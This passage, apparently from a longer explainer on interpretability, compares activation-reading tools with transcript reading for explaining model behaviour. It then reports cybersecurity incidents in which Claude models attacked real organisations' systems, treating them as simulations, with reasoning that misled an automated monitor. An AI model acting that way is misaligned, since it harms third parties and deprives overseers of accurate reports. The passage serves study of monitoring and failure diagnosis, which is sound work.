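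Reasoning reduced the first part from 0.467 to 0.268 but increased the second from 0.214 to 0.314. The agent apparently made better use of its beliefs, even though the probes decoded its position less accurately afterwards. The starting figure is weakly supported, however, because the values inferred before reasoning predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

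The valve manufacturer could combine a behavioural test with a probe to separate faults that look identical in a lookup record. Suppose the agent opens Alder's audit report and orders from Alder anyway. As in the earlier test, the manufacturer changes "lapsed" to "valid" in the report and compares the orders. It also trains a probe to read the certificate's status just before the agent names a supplier. Reading it right after the word "lapsed" would prove little, since the probe might only be detecting the word.

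| Probe finds the lapse | Editing the report changes the orders | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | the agent never represented the lapse |
| yes | no | it represented the lapse but did not use it |
| yes | yes | it used the lapse, but something else can outweigh it |
| no | yes | the probe missed information that the agent used |

The first explanation is the least certain, because a better probe might find a representation of the lapse. If that explanation is right, a shorter document or a tool that returns only the certificate's status might solve the problem. Neither would help an agent that already represents the lapse but does not use it. For that agent, the manufacturer could try making a valid certificate an explicit condition of every order.

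## Whether reading activations adds to reading the transcript

The valve manufacturer could train a probe to read the certificate's status because it already suspected the certificate. Often nobody knows what to look for, so researchers have built tools that describe activations in words. These tools are worth using only if they reveal something that a careful reader of the transcript would miss. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) directly compared evidence from activations with evidence from transcripts. They judged explanations by the predictions they support, the approach mentioned earlier for the coding error with misleading parameter names.

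### Finding odd behaviour and its causes

To get test questions with known answers, the researchers built an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times.
2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a single answer shows the behaviour.
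3. *Investigate.* An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the model answers again 30 times, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. *Verify.* A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

The coding error came from Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 answers, and with "upper" and "lower" it occurred in about 57%. Removing all the surrounding code barely changed the error rate.

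The researchers use only the measured effects of the edits as the truth, since many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test question describes a behaviour and an edit, and asks whether the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15. For example, the answer for renaming the parameters is yes, because it changed the frequency by 83 points. The edits that had no effect are not obviously irrelevant, because the agent had considered each of them worth testing.

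### Three tools for reading activations

A predictor, which is itself a language model, reads the transcript and the question and gives the probability that the answer is yes. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of these tools:

| Tool | What the predictor selects | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | part of the transcript, and a question about it | an answer from a model trained to answer questions about activations |
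| Natural-language autoencoder | up to 32 positions in the text | a written description of the activations at each position |
| Sparse autoencoder | up to 32 positions in the text | the 15 most active features at each position, each with a short label |

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the second tool. It consists of two modules trained together, one to turn an activation into text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text.

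The predictors could read activations but not change them, so they could not use steering or activation patching. A predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

### No improvement over the transcript

This table gives the AUC for telling apart questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no, on 1,294 questions about Gemma.

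| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro significantly worse. The tools also did not help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned before answering.

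The researchers tried to get more out of the tools by varying the number of calls and positions. The resulting AUCs differed from the transcript-only AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, which did not help either. The transcript-only scores are well below 1, so there seems to be room for improvement, though an unknown number of effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

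### One tool that helped and misled

The tools did change the predictors' answers. Two examples from earlier runs of the test show how the natural-language autoencoder could help or harm.

A user had asked for the best small model for building a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. From the transcript alone, the predictor estimated a 50% chance that Gemma would stop recommending it if the prompt added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The tool's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. The predictor inferred that Gemma wasn't considering this difference, so the reminder was less likely to help, and lowered its estimate to 25%. The revision was in the right direction, because Gemma made the same mistake with the reminder in the prompt.

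In the other example, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool to look up the goals of a channel named "xqc". The prompt contained that name only once, as the default setting of a different tool. From the transcript alone, the predictor estimated a 56% chance that changing this default would change Gemma's behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had picked a celebrity and lowered its estimate to 32%. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour, which shows that Gemma had copied the name from there.

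A purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by copying a supplier number from the settings of an unrelated tool. This would be a fault in executing, but a plausible description of the agent's activations could lead the manufacturer to look for a preference for that supplier.

In the chatbot example, the predictor relied on what the descriptions left out, which is risky when a tool leaves out so much. Over the whole test, the natural-language autoencoder changed Opus 4.8's answer on 16% of the questions where the edit had an effect and 10% of those where it didn't. More than four fifths of these changes were towards predicting no effect. Accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

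### The missing causal link

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output almost always mentions both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever that one causes the other. Of the 479 questions where the edit changed the behaviour, they found an explicit causal statement in the autoencoder's descriptions for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of these questions, but also for 30% of the questions where the edit made no difference. Adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUC by 0.001.

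The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a secret into a model and asked an investigator to find it. For example, a model might hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word is active inside the model but not in the text, so an investigator only has to look for something out of place. Ordinary mistakes usually come from something already in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so the cause doesn't stand out.

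Activations alone may not contain the causal link, or they may contain it but the tools fail to describe it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence for the second explanation in two small models. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and the transcript did not show whether the hint had caused the answer. A probe could detect from the activations whether it had, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Better tools might therefore close some of the gap. As in failure attribution, though, the probe learned from labelled examples, and the labels came from runs without the hint.

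The way developers score natural-language autoencoders may also hide the problem. Suppose the first module always swapped the words "valid" and "lapsed", and the second module swapped them back. The second module would rebuild the activations just as accurately, but the manufacturer reading the text would be wrong every time. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Private codes of this kind did not explain the poor results in the experiments, but a high score still doesn't guarantee that the text is true. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that rebuilding activations more accurately doesn't necessarily mean rebuilding behaviour more accurately.

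### How far the result extends

CHIVE's test involves few agents and no long runs. About 91% of the prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, the longest prompt had 8,000 characters, and the model's answers stopped at 500 tokens. The transcript of a hundred-step agent run is harder to read, so the tools might add more there, but they would also have many more positions at which to produce irrelevant descriptions.

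The behaviours were also fairly simple, and editing the prompt could reveal their causes. Developers more often use these tools when no such check is available, for example to find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a safety test. In a commentary in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls the comparison fair but says it does not test the strongest case for interpretability. Even so, there is little reason to trust a tool's uncheckable answers if it adds nothing when its answers can be checked. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence.

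Some researchers defend the tools as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. When they gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour, the models included the suggested cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports little benefit from applying activation oracles to safety-relevant tasks.

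The transcript is still not a reliable explanation of a model's choice. In one CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from the top of a list of 14 shows in all 30 answers. When the agent moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. The model's original reasoning cited the show's popularity but not its position, just as the shoppers left position out of their reasons for choosing stockings.

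### Models that discounted what they saw

Anthropic revised its account of a real incident after relying too heavily on the models' written reasoning. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had taken harmful actions against real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In their reasoning, they repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this largely at face value. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew that account and concluded that the models had disregarded or misread good evidence that their surroundings were real. On this view, the models had found the evidence they needed but failed to integrate it.

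The reasoning had also misled an automated monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results.

To test whether the models could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed individual tool results to fresh copies of the same model, without the rest of the run.

| Share of evidence judged to be real | Shown alone | During the run |
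|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% |

The first row exaggerates the difference because Anthropic asked the fresh copies a direct question that the original often didn't address. The second row is a fairer comparison because it covers a period when the research model was trying to work out whether its surroundings were real.

A model that has been told it is in a simulation also has some reason to be sceptical of signs that its surroundings are real. Suppose the instructions justify starting with a 1% chance that they are real, and each result is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, one result raises the probability to about 4%, and five raise it to about 91%, so the model could reasonably ignore the first sign but not dozens of them. This calculation assumes the results are independent, but the research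 model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet, and a good enough replica would produce all the same signs. The model was wrong to find such an elaborate replica more plausible than a configuration error.

### What changed the models' actions

Anthropic also edited the saved transcripts and let the models continue from there. The percentages show how often each response occurred before and after the edit.

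| Model | Edit | Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | stronger signs that the surroundings were real | said the target might be real | 11% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | the same | continued with its plan | about 45% | about 45% |
| Research model | a statement in its own reasoning that the surroundings were real | stopped | 5.5% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | evidence that the company was real | acted against the company | 69% | 67% |
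| Opus 4.7 | a notice that access was not permitted | acted against the company | 69% | 23% |

An integration fault best explains the research model's failure, because the model acted on the correct conclusion when it was already in its reasoning. However, a model might also treat a sentence stating the conclusion as an instruction.

With Mythos 5, by contrast, the added signs made the model far more likely to say that the target might be real, but no less likely to continue. This suggests an additional fault in choosing, which Anthropic calls recklessness. When told unambiguously that the system was real, the model did stop its original plan, but in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

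Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, but it assumed that the exercise's organisers had permission to include it. Its main fault was therefore in how it framed what the task allowed. Three models had harmed real organisations, apparently through faults at different stages.

A separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute supports the idea that Mythos 5's problem was not only integration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

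Activations added little to these diagnoses. Anthropic applied a natural-language autoencoder to 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's descriptions of the activations indicated that the surroundings were real. This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the descriptions can also contain fabricated details. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often such descriptions appear when the surroundings really are simulated. Anthropic considers the activation evidence inconclusive.

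### Testing the integration diagnosis

The edits to Mythos 5's transcript added new evidence, so they don't show whether the model could have reached the right conclusion from what it had already seen. A better test would add no new facts. Just before the first harmful step, researchers could insert a list of the results so far and a correct statement of what they imply together. A control version would contain the same list without the conclusion.

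If the model stops more often when given the conclusion than when given only the list, its failure to combine the evidence contributed to the harm. If it accepts the conclusion and continues anyway, the fault is in how it chooses what to do. If it rejects the conclusion, the test hasn't corrected the failure to combine the evidence and can't show what the model would have done with a correct belief.

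Where the text is inserted would also matter. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems the exercise covered, the model stopped in 90% of cases when the reminder came last, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed it. Researchers would therefore need to try inserting the list at several points, including before the model had committed to a plan.

Saved transcripts are a better starting point than a new simulation, because a model in a simulation would be right to call its surroundings simulated. But the same problem arises as soon as the model acts, since another model has to make up the results.
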